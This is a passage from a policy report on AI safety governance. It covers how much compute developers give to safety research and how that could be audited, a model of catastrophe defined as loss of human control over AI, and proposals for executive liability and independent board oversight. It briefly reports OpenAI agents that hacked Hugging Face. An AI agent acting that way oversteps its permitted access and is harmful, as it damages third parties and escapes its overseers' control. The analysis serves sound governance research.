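| Serving customers | 21%, including 2% that feeds back into training |
| Idle | 7% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder for a developer to inflate its safety figure, but it also undercounts useful safety work. A developer might drop a valuable project that improves both because it would make the published figures look worse. The rule suits Dean and Larsen's main purpose, slowing capability research, better than it suits a minimum safety budget.

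Cheating is the larger worry. Lifland identifies two basic methods: misleading auditors about the jobs they can see, and running forbidden work on chips they don't know about, perhaps rented from another company. Executives could also lie, or staff could mislabel jobs without the executives' knowledge. Auditors would have less evidence about work for customers whose agreements prevent the developer from keeping their data, because the logs would contain no transcripts of it.

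Dean and Larsen accept that their basic procedure is too weak to verify a slowdown that developers had strong reasons to evade. They think extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even in that case. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error would exceed the 4% that goes to non-capability research in their example. An audit with that margin of error could catch a developer that secretly doubled its capability research, but it could miss one that used no compute for safety.

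A board safety committee would face fewer of these difficulties than a regulator, because it could use the same logs inside the company and ask safety staff whether they had received their compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, knew that it had not received its compute.

### Who should give up the compute

Compute for safety has to come either from customers, who get slower or more limited services, or from capability research, which delays the next model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares these options in a mathematical model.

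The model covers one developer over 18 months, starting when AI can automate software engineering and ending when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. The developer's compute doubles every six months, with 50% initially going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Catastrophe in the model means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

The danger grows as the AI becomes more capable. Some of it builds up with every month that a powerful model is in use, and some comes from each advance to a stronger one. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). Adding up the danger over the whole period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

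P = 1 − e^(−H).

Gan takes the starting probability of 75% from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project. The figure is a judgement about a hypothetical scenario.

A regulator then shifts compute to safety under two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No advance in capability may be delayed by more than 12 months.

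If the developer takes the compute only from customers and keeps the safety share constant over time, it can raise that share from 5% to 14.8%, which reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Spending more of the safety compute early reduces the probability to 51% with the same loss to customers. The safety share then starts above a third and falls to 5% by the time the AI is halfway to its final capability. Early research helps more because it reduces all later danger. Customers also lose less at that stage because the models are weaker and there is less compute to divide.

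If the starting probability is 25%, the same approach reduces the risk to 14%. In both cases, total danger, H, falls by just under half, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

That cut depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan chose a value under which pausing capability progress for the first 12 months would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, again adapting a judgement from the AI Futures Project. When Gan instead assumed that safety research is only a quarter as productive, the risk was 97.9% without extra safety compute and 96.8% with a constant safety share of 14.5%.

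The model also leaves out the pressure to grow. Its developer has no aims of its own and carries out the regulator's plan, and the regulator can see how the developer uses its compute. Rivals do not respond, and in the main version the danger ends after 18 months. Gan therefore describes what a rule might achieve if a developer followed it, without testing whether one would.

They are more useful for deciding what kind of rule to write. A flat percentage may be worse than one that starts high and falls, so the shrinking share in OpenAI's promise was not necessarily a flaw. But Gan's best schedule starts above a third, while the Superalignment team reportedly received 1–2%.

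The model also helps to show when compute for safety should come from capability research rather than from customers. In Gan's main case, where customers can use all the compute that becomes available once the research is finished, it is better to take the compute from customers. When capability research uses more than about 64% of compute, it is better to take it from research, because trimming such a large share causes little delay. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should make room for additional safety work by slowing capability research, but acknowledges that the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below the 64% threshold.

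This is the harder choice for a company that fears falling behind. If a safety budget does not specify where the compute comes from, executives may well choose the source that least harms their competitive position. The White House accord does not specify a source and, as Gan points out, sets no amount of compute for safety research.

### What developers disclose

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers report how they allocate compute, and it published a snapshot of its own figures. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

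The estimate covers one week, and Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels. It also measures safety's share of research compute, not of all compute. If research accounted for 73% of the total, safety would have received about 4.4%, slightly less than the 5% the AI Futures Project would start with. The one-third target from 2023 is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, but it applies to money and includes ethical use. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check such figures.

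The compute figures that Gan draws from Anthropic's share prospectus separate use by paying customers from all other use, but they do not separate safety research from capability research. The prospectus describes Anthropic's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company plans and assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", which is close to the opposite of a ring-fenced safety budget.

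A low compute share understates what a developer gives up for safety. Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it has delayed releases and limited access to new models while its safety measures caught up, which can cost far more than the chips safety researchers use. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to bear such costs because Anthropic wants to look like a normal business to investors.

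Less information is available about the other developers. Outside estimates cited by Gan put research at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, but they don't show how much of that research was for safety. OpenAI does not appear to have published how it has used the 20% of compute it promised in 2023. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish what share of their resources goes to safety.

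Dean and Larsen want developers to put these figures where a false statement would have consequences. They would start with the safety documents that California requires and move the figures into financial reports as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and directors would then check the numbers more carefully to be sure they were not lying.

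## Proposals to make executives personally liable

Personal liability for misleading investors gives chief executives a reason to double-check compute reports. Some senators, lawyers and investors want executives to face similar liability for releasing a dangerous model. California's and New York's frontier AI laws penalise only companies. In October 2026, two US senators announced a bill that would go further, and one of them said executives could face prison.

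### When a company cannot pay for the harm

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell studied people and companies that can cause more harm than they can pay for. For example, a developer worth $100 billion that risked causing $1 trillion of harm could lose at most $100 billion, so it would have no financial reason to take the other $900 billion into account.

A developer will spend less on safety if it would pay for only part of the harm from a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cause $1 trillion of harm, of which the developer would pay $100 billion, and an $800 million safeguard would cut the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $500 million in expected damages, so the developer would not buy it.

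The developer's incentive to buy the safeguard also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the developer would still face $500 million in expected damages after buying the safeguard. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts would treat the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would eliminate the full $1 billion in expected damages, which is more than the safeguard costs. Shavell showed that negligence can therefore produce more care than strict liability when a company cannot pay in full, as long as courts can tell whether it was careful.

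*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives two reference points for the size of an AI disaster: Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic's $131 billion in hand would just cover damage on the scale of Katrina. Its May 2026 valuation was about 6% of the pandemic's cost, and its shares would probably be worth much less after a disaster it had caused.

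### What a penalty on a person adds

Executives cannot fill that gap with their own money. Even someone with a fortune of $10 billion could pay only 1% of a $1 trillion loss, so the case for personal liability depends on whether it would change executives' decisions.

Polinsky and Shavell's *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?* (1993) argues that penalties on individuals are useful when a company's own punishments are too weak. A company that pays for the harm its employees cause already has a reason to discipline careless ones. But its punishments are mostly limited to dismissal and lost pay, whereas the state can take a person's savings or send them to prison.

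Suppose an executive gains $20 million in stock by rushing a launch that has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident. If the company can take back at most $50 million after an accident, the executive's expected loss is $5 million, so rushing is profitable. If a court could take another $450 million, the expected loss would be $50 million and rushing would be unprofitable. But if the company could take back $300 million itself, the expected loss would already be $30 million, so the court's penalty would not be needed to make rushing unprofitable.

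Some frontier AI developers have little power to punish their chief executive. Meta's board can hardly threaten Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the stockholder vote. A company that could not pay for the damage from a disaster also has too little reason to discipline an executive for risking one.

However, such penalties are a weak deterrent against rare disasters. If the chance of an accident is one in 1,000, even losing $500 million is an expected loss of only $500,000, far below the $20 million gain. Prison might frighten an executive more, but it too would come only after the disaster, if at all. Personal penalties would probably deter executives more effectively if they applied to conduct that investigators can observe before an accident, such as skipping a required test or lying about its result.

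### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Delaware's duty of oversight grew out of a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals. In 2006 the state's Supreme Court held that directors breach the duty if they utterly fail to set up a risk-reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Either way, they must have known they were not doing their job, so a board that read the safety reports and judged them badly has not breached the duty.

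Stockholders who sue over oversight do so on the company's behalf, and they face several obstacles:

1. They usually have to show that at least half the board could not judge the claim impartially.
2. They must support this with specific facts before they can demand testimony or internal emails. They can first ask to inspect company records, but Delaware narrowed that right in 2025, mostly to formal documents such as board minutes.
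3. They then have to prove bad faith.

The judge in the Caremark case called directors' failure to oversee their company "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Stockholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell and of Boeing got past the early stages after fatal safety failures, but most plaintiffs do not. Any money stockholders win in these suits goes to the company, not to the people it harmed.

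The duty is also difficult to apply to AI because Delaware judges have mostly applied it to violations of law, and releasing a dangerous model may be legal. They have been reluctant to apply it to business risks that turned out badly. New AI laws could therefore strengthen the duty even if they don't mention directors. California, for example, now penalises large developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks, so a board that knowingly allowed this would be ignoring a violation of law.

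The duty also covers senior managers. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge ruled that officers must report and respond to serious warning signs within their own area of responsibility.

### Stricter models from food, accounting and banking

American food law is much harder on executives. In the early 1970s, federal inspectors found evidence of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The company pleaded guilty, but its president, John Park, went to trial and explained that he had passed the matter to subordinates he trusted. A jury convicted him, and the court fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975.

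Prosecutors had to show only that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to show that he intended to break the law or took part in the violation himself. Under this rule, known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can escape conviction by showing that he or she was powerless to prevent the violation. A first offence under the food and drug law carries up to a year in prison. Congress would have to make some failure by AI developers a crime of this kind before the doctrine could apply to their executives.

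The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in the company's controls. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison, rising to $5 million and 20 years if the violation is wilful.

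An AI version of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act could require the chief executive to certify before a release that the company had run every test and installed every safeguard its policy required. Prosecutors could then compare the certificate with internal records, without waiting for a disaster or tracing harm to a model. They would still need to prove what the executive knew. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the Act, said his subordinates had deceived him. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

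Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes it harder for senior bankers to blame subordinates. It began in 2016, after a parliamentary inquiry found that senior bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The regulator must approve each senior manager. The bank gives the regulator a written statement of each manager's responsibilities and a map of how responsibilities are divided across the bank. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can identify the responsible manager and fine or ban them, but only if it shows that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

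In 2023, for example, a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration in 2018 that locked many customers out of their accounts. The bank had already paid £48.65 million in fines. Under a similar scheme, one executive at an AI developer might answer for testing before release, another for monitoring AI agents inside the company and a third for protecting the model from theft. But Britain's scheme relies on regulators who know banking well and can refuse to approve a manager. No American agency has that power over AI developers.

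### What AI laws and bills would do

Lawmakers have mostly directed their rules at companies.

| Law or bill | Who could be penalised | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER bill | Developers, and possibly individuals who wilfully defy an emergency order | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
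| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developers and operators of AI agents, including executives according to Murphy | Announced on 1 October 2026 |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law fines executives for a company's failure to comply.

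The FRONTIER bill, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require reports on models and safety incidents, and independent audits of larger developers. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. Federal law generally allows prosecutors to charge anyone who helps commit a federal crime or wilfully causes one, so an executive who deliberately kept a suspended model running could probably be charged. That offence would not cover an executive who recklessly launched a model before any order was issued. The bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, which make up much of the California and New York laws.

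The AI Agent Accountability Act comes closest to punishing executives for unsafe products. The bill, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or should have known, that an AI agent was capable of hacking and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

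Frontier AI developers routinely test their models for hacking ability, so they could hardly deny knowing about that ability. Most trials would probably be about whether the precautions were reasonable. It is less clear whether a chief executive counts as a "developer". The hacking law already applies to individuals as well as companies, and 葉 reports Murphy's view that executives could be jailed if their products cause damage. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Murphy promised to make developers put safety first "or Face Prison Time". But unless the bill makes executives answerable for the company's offence, as the food law does, prosecutors would have to prove each executive's own part in it.

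Reports also differ on whether the bill has been introduced. LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the senators had announced plans to introduce it, while Graham wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) that they had already done so. The bill faces opposition from Hawley's own party. Most Republicans at his hearing on 30 September stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

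Other federal proposals would make it easier to sue companies. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, October 2026). Senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026).

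Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, might make executives personally liable, though that may not be its purpose. It would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as those that kill at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It defines developers to include anyone who controls one through "day-to-day managerial authority" over building, testing or releasing models. That seems to describe many chief executives, who could then owe billions of dollars even if they had done nothing wrong.

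The definition excludes passive investors and directors without such authority, which should protect most members of a board safety committee. But a committee that approved every release might come close to managing releases, so the bill could discourage directors from accepting the power to approve them. The bill also cancels contracts that make others, such as customers, pay the developer's liability, but it does not stop a developer from covering the losses of its own people, including its chief executive.

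### Who wants executives to be liable

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair-supplement company Nutrafol, argues for personal liability from his own experience in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026). He writes that liability made him look for dangers that were not on a safety checklist and meant that problems reached him early. Park was convicted under the same food and drug law that covers supplements. Tsetis's example shows how an executive may react to that law, but it is one man's account of his own successful company.

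Tsetis invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he could lose money if liability slowed them down. He also expects accountability to build the public trust that AI companies need, which would benefit his investments. He would hold executives responsible for knowingly releasing seriously dangerous systems, underfunding safety teams, ignoring their warnings or hiding problems from regulators and the public, but not for every failure. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

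Hawley compares AI agents to any other dangerous product and says that people who make one recklessly should answer for the damage. He and Murphy have a political incentive to threaten prison, which attracts more publicity than a record-keeping rule, but their bill addresses a real gap. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that prosecutors may struggle to apply hacking laws to AI agents because they must prove intent, a requirement written for human offenders. He also recommended strict liability for developers, which LaCasse says he would apply to serious injuries and deaths connected to AI cyberattacks.

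In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), AI liability researcher Darryl Slabe proposes a new crime that only companies could commit. It would be modelled on the British offence of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a set threshold. The company could avoid conviction only by proving it had taken reasonable precautions. The crime would also cover systems used only inside the company, such as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face.

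As a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe had led work on workplace manslaughter laws under which company officers can face up to 25 years in prison. His proposed AI offence would not apply to individuals, but he argues that convicting a company still damages its officers' careers and reputations. A conviction could also let a court withdraw a model or put the company on probation. He expects few convictions but hopes the threat of one would change how companies behave.

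### Objections to personal liability

It can be very hard to connect one executive's decision with harm a model causes months later. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI was involved. Even if investigators trace the theft to a particular model, hundreds of people may have worked on it, and other companies may have modified it. This is a serious problem for penalties that depend on harm, but a much smaller one for penalties for false safety certificates, because prosecutors need only show that the executive signed the certificate knowing it was untrue.

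Companies may also name someone with little power as the person liable. At OpenAI, for example, the obvious choice might have been Jan Leike, whose Superalignment team reportedly could not get the compute it asked for. Punishing him for any resulting safety failure would have been unfair and would have put no pressure on those who controlled the resources. A law could avoid this by naming the chief executive, or by requiring that the liable person have the power to delay a release.

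Perhaps the most worrying objection is that personal liability could encourage concealment. If executives are liable only for risks they knew about, they have a reason not to ask about risks. Similarly, Jennifer Arlen showed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that a company may monitor its staff less if the evidence it finds makes its own conviction more likely. Slabe describes how Anthropic searched its own records after the Hugging Face attack and disclosed three intrusions it had missed. Executives who feared prosecution might have decided against that search.

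Lawmakers could reduce this risk by punishing executives for problems they should have known about, as the Hawley-Murphy bill would. They could also reduce penalties for executives who report problems promptly and increase them for those who hide them. The two measures work best together, because a "should have known" rule makes ignorance less useful as a defence, but an executive who has already discovered a problem may still hope that nobody else finds it.

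Personal liability can also make executives too cautious. Executives facing prison bear a large share of the consequences of a mistake but receive only a small share of the public benefit of a useful model. They might delay a tool that finds security flaws, leaving those flaws open to attackers for longer, or spend money on lawyers and paperwork that do little for safety. Supporters of liability would accept some delay, since executives now have strong financial reasons to release models too early. The risk of excessive caution is greatest under a rule that punishes executives even if they were careful.

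Good managers might refuse jobs that carry personal liability, leaving them to people who worry less about the law. Banks and food companies still find chief executives despite similar risks, so a complete exodus seems unlikely. Safety jobs could be harder to fill, especially if they carry much of the legal risk for a small fraction of the chief executive's pay. Developers might also move sensitive work abroad, although a law that applied to any model offered in the United States would limit the benefit.

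Insurance and reimbursement by the company can make an executive's personal penalty too weak. Britain's financial regulators therefore forbid firms from paying a manager's regulatory fine and restrict insurance against it. American lawmakers would probably need a similar ban. An executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to an insurer, but juries may hesitate to convict someone who was merely careless if the penalty is prison.

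### Making the company pay instead

Strict company liability avoids several of these problems. Victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless or identify the executive responsible, and they can claim from a company that has far more money than any one person. The company can decide which safeguards to buy and whom to discipline. Its managers also have less reason to avoid learning about dangers, since the company is liable whether or not they knew.

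Slabe describes a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil to treat frontier AI development like keeping wild animals, whose owners must pay for the harm they cause even after taking every precaution. American courts could in principle do this without a new statute. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges hesitate to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities that carry this liability, and usually do not apply it once a product has left its maker's control.

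Strict liability alone also doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a much larger one, courts should add punitive damages for the part of the larger harm that the company could not have paid for. Suppose an accident causes $50 million of damage but had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, and the company is worth $100 billion. The company could not have paid $900 billion of the larger loss, so the court would add a thousandth of that amount, or $900 million, in punitive damages.

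The company would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. But nobody can measure such a probability reliably. The extra $900 million is also 18 times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages above nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Weil's plan might therefore need smaller awards or a different kind of penalty.

Friedman, a law student who was a research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes making rival developers pay whatever the responsible company could not. Each rival's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from measures such as its compute, the size of its models and its AI revenue. In the example at the start, the other developers would together owe $900 billion. This liability would give developers a strong reason to watch one another, and a company that found a better way to control AI would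 gain by sharing it.

The scheme could make a company less careful if it expected its rivals to pay for the harm it caused. Friedman's main answer is to make the company use up its own money first. He acknowledges that this could destroy a company that was about to make an important safety discovery, so he considers having rivals start paying before that point and making the company repay them over time. Even the whole industry might not have enough money to cover a disaster as costly as the pandemic.

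Friedman suggests that the scheme include an antitrust exemption so that rivals can agree on safety practices and audits, although he thinks many such agreements would be legal anyway. AI companies have also asked Congress for an antitrust exemption. LaCasse reports that Hawley rejected the idea at the September hearing because he did not want the companies "colluding any further".

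## Statistical studies of independent directors and risk committees

Besides the threat of liability, a board can restrain executives before anything goes wrong. For decades, economists have tested, mostly at banks and large American corporations, whether a board's membership affects what the company does. Adding independent directors has made little difference on average. Banks with powerful risk managers had smaller losses on their worst days, but when a law forced banks to set up risk committees, researchers detected no resulting fall in risk.

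### Why simple comparisons mislead

*The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (Bhagat and Black, 1998) followed large American companies over long periods. Bhagat and Black measured independence as the share of independent directors minus the share of insiders, so a ten-member board with seven independent directors, two executives and the company's outside lawyer would score 0.5. Companies with higher scores did not perform better. Less profitable companies tended to make their boards more independent, but Bhagat and Black found no evidence that this helped them.

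If struggling companies are the ones that add independent directors, independent boards will look bad in a simple comparison even if they do some good. Safety committees will look more effective than they are if the companies that set them up were already careful.

*Boards, and the Directors Who Sit on Them* (2017) points out that researchers also can't see how a board reaches its decisions. Nine independent directors who always defer to the chief executive look the same in the data as nine who argue.

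Natural experiments reduce the bias that arises when companies choose their own boards. Suppose a new law forces some companies to change their boards. If profits then rise by 3% at those companies and by 2% at companies that already complied, the estimated effect of the law is 1 percentage point. A recession or boom that affects both groups equally doesn't change this estimate. The estimate is wrong if profits in the two groups would have grown at different rates without the law.

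### When outsiders struggle to understand the company

American regulators created such an experiment around the time of the Enron scandal. Stock exchange rules in 1999 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, and from 2003 the exchanges also required boards to have a majority of independent directors. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) used these rules to estimate how independent directors affect a company's performance. They compared companies that fell short of the rules in 2000 with those that already met them, and followed both groups to 2005.

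They also estimated how hard it was for outsiders to understand each company, using the number of stock analysts who covered it, how much the analysts' profit forecasts differed and how wrong those forecasts were.

On average, the additional independent directors had no significant effect, but this average combined two opposite results, which Tung (2011) describes in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*. The table shows the change associated with a 10% increase in the share of independent directors. Tobin's Q is the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets.

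| Measure | Quarter of companies easiest for outsiders to understand | Quarter hardest to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

These results fit Adams and Ferreira's theory that a board depends on what managers tell it. However, analysts' forecasts are a rough guide to what directors know. Tung points out that directors have much better access to the company than analysts do, and that managers can make forecasts more accurate by giving analysts more guidance.

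The comparison has another weakness. As Kay and Vojtech (2015) note in *Corporate Governance Responses to Director Rule Changes*, companies whose boards did not meet the new rules had chosen those boards, so they may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their performance. Some companies did not need new directors to comply. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017), the rules' definition of independence let companies reclassify certain existing directors as independent. Signatories of the White House accord could do the same, since the accord does not define independence.

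Frontier AI developers are probably among the hardest companies to understand. Much of what a safety committee would need to know, such as what an unreleased model can do, is secret and highly technical, and the company's own researchers may be unsure about it. Share sales by OpenAI and Anthropic would attract analysts, but analysts forecast earnings, not the chance that a model will help someone carry out a cyberattack.

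Still, Duchin and colleagues measured financial performance. A director who delayed a dangerous model would reduce that year's revenue and so look like a bad director in their data. Their findings are a good reason to give outside directors their own sources of information, but they give little reason to keep outsiders off the board.

### Ties to the chief executive

Directors can be independent on paper and still be close to the chief executive. Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim studied this in *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), using the boards of Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They looked for five things that a director might have in common with the chief executive:

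- attendance at the same university at about the same time
- military service
- the region where they were born
- academic discipline
- industry

They classed a director with two or more of these ties as socially dependent on the chief executive. Tung reports that boards with a majority of formally independent directors did not pay chief executives significantly less than other boards. Boards where most directors were also socially independent paid $3.3 million less, compared with average pay of $12.8 million. Chief executives with socially dependent boards were also less likely to lose their jobs.

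Setting pay is very different from judging the safety of a model, but both can require directors to disappoint the chief executive. Hwang and Kim did not account for some other sources of influence, such as whether the chief executive was already in the job when a director joined the board. Their results may therefore partly reflect directors' gratitude for being appointed.

Under their definition, expertise can conflict with independence. A computer scientist who has worked in AI has two ties, discipline and industry, to a chief executive with the same background. All three AI safety experts on the committee that Fan and Nguyen propose could therefore count as socially dependent. A committee with one AI specialist and two directors from aviation or nuclear power would have fewer such ties. Tung doubts that any rule could list every connection that matters, since people can also bond over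 religion or charity work.

There is little evidence on expertise. Duchin and colleagues found that performance did not depend significantly on whether directors had financial expertise, worked at a university, or were executives or consultants elsewhere. None of these shows that a director understands the company's technology, so the result is little help in deciding whether a safety committee needs AI specialists.

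Directors also need enough time. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, studied boards where most outside directors held at least three directorships. When the company did badly, even independent boards with such busy directors were no more likely to replace the chief executive than boards dominated by insiders.

Committee work can also compete with the board's other jobs. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, found that boards monitored managers better but gave weaker strategic advice when most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* suggests that directors who spend more time on committees that exclude managers have fewer opportunities to question managers. A developer that adds a safety committee would do better to appoint new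 directors to it than to give its audit committee members another job.

### Independent boards in the financial crisis

*Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) studied 296 of the world's largest financial firms, based in 30 countries, from January 2007 to September 2008. Shareholders of firms with more independent boards had worse returns.

Erkens and his co-authors looked for signs that independent directors had encouraged risky investments before the crisis, but found none in the firms' estimated chances of default or in how much their share prices moved. They did find that firms with more independent boards raised more money during the crisis by selling new shares. When they excluded firms that had raised money this way, the link between independence and poor returns was no longer statistically significant.

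Selling shares in a crisis protects a bank's lenders at the expense of its existing shareholders. For example, a bank might owe $100 billion and have assets that are equally likely to end up worth $90 billion or $120 billion. The table shows the average value of each group's claim, in billions of dollars, before and after the bank raises $10 billion.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | 95 | 100 |
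| Original shareholders | 10 | 5 |
| New shareholders | 0 | 10 |

The lenders now get all their money back even in the bad case. The new shareholders' stake is worth what they paid for it, so the lenders' gain of $5 billion comes entirely from the original shareholders.

Firms that raised more capital were also less likely to disappear from the stock exchange during the crisis than firms that had been performing similarly. They did no better than those firms afterwards, perhaps because government rescues helped weaker rivals.

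For AI safety, this is probably the most encouraging finding about independent directors. They seem to have accepted a cost to shareholders that protected other people, which is roughly what a safety committee would do by delaying a model. But Erkens and colleagues could not randomly assign boards to firms, and firms with independent boards may have been under more pressure from regulators to raise money. The directors were also responding to a crisis everyone could see, whereas a safety committee would often have to act on test results while the company was doing well.

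Independence from shareholders may matter as much as independence from managers. Firms in which large investors such as pension and mutual funds held more shares took more risk before the crisis and had bigger losses during it. In *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz found that banks whose boards scored higher on a measure of friendliness to shareholders had significantly worse returns from July 2007 to December 2008. These banks had been no less risky before the crisis, and they cut their lending more during it. Stulz (2012) gives the sample as 164 banks in 31 countries, each with more than $50 billion of assets.

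A board that serves shareholders well may therefore be no safer for everyone else. For a safety director, having no financial interest in the company's growth may matter more than never having worked there.

Stulz also reports that the banks that did better had a tangible equity ratio 50% higher in 2006. This ratio measures the share of a bank's assets that its shareholders have funded, excluding assets such as goodwill that may be worthless in a crisis. Like a ring-fenced safety budget, this capital is committed before anyone knows whether it will be needed. But capital absorbs losses automatically, while safety researchers may spend their whole budget without finding a solution.

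### Banks with powerful risk managers

The best evidence that internal controls can reduce risk comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. They collected data on 72 listed American banking groups, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets in 2007, and scored each group's risk management in each year from 1994 to 2009. The score combines six facts about the bank:

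1. whether it had a chief risk officer, an executive responsible for risk across the whole company
2. whether that person was an executive officer
3. whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
4. how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
5. whether at least one independent director on the committee overseeing risk had worked in banking or finance
6. whether that committee met more often than average

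The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days, about 12 days a year. It averaged 4.7% across the sample. Banks whose score was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between banks, had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, the difference was 13.2%. For an average bank, these differences would mean losing 4.4% or 4.1%, respectively, on one of its worst days instead of 4.7%, a modest but useful improvement.

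Banks with high scores in 2005 and 2006 also did better in the crisis, with fewer bad loans and higher profits. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against taking the size of the crisis estimates too seriously, because the comparisons between banks don't adjust for every lasting difference between them.

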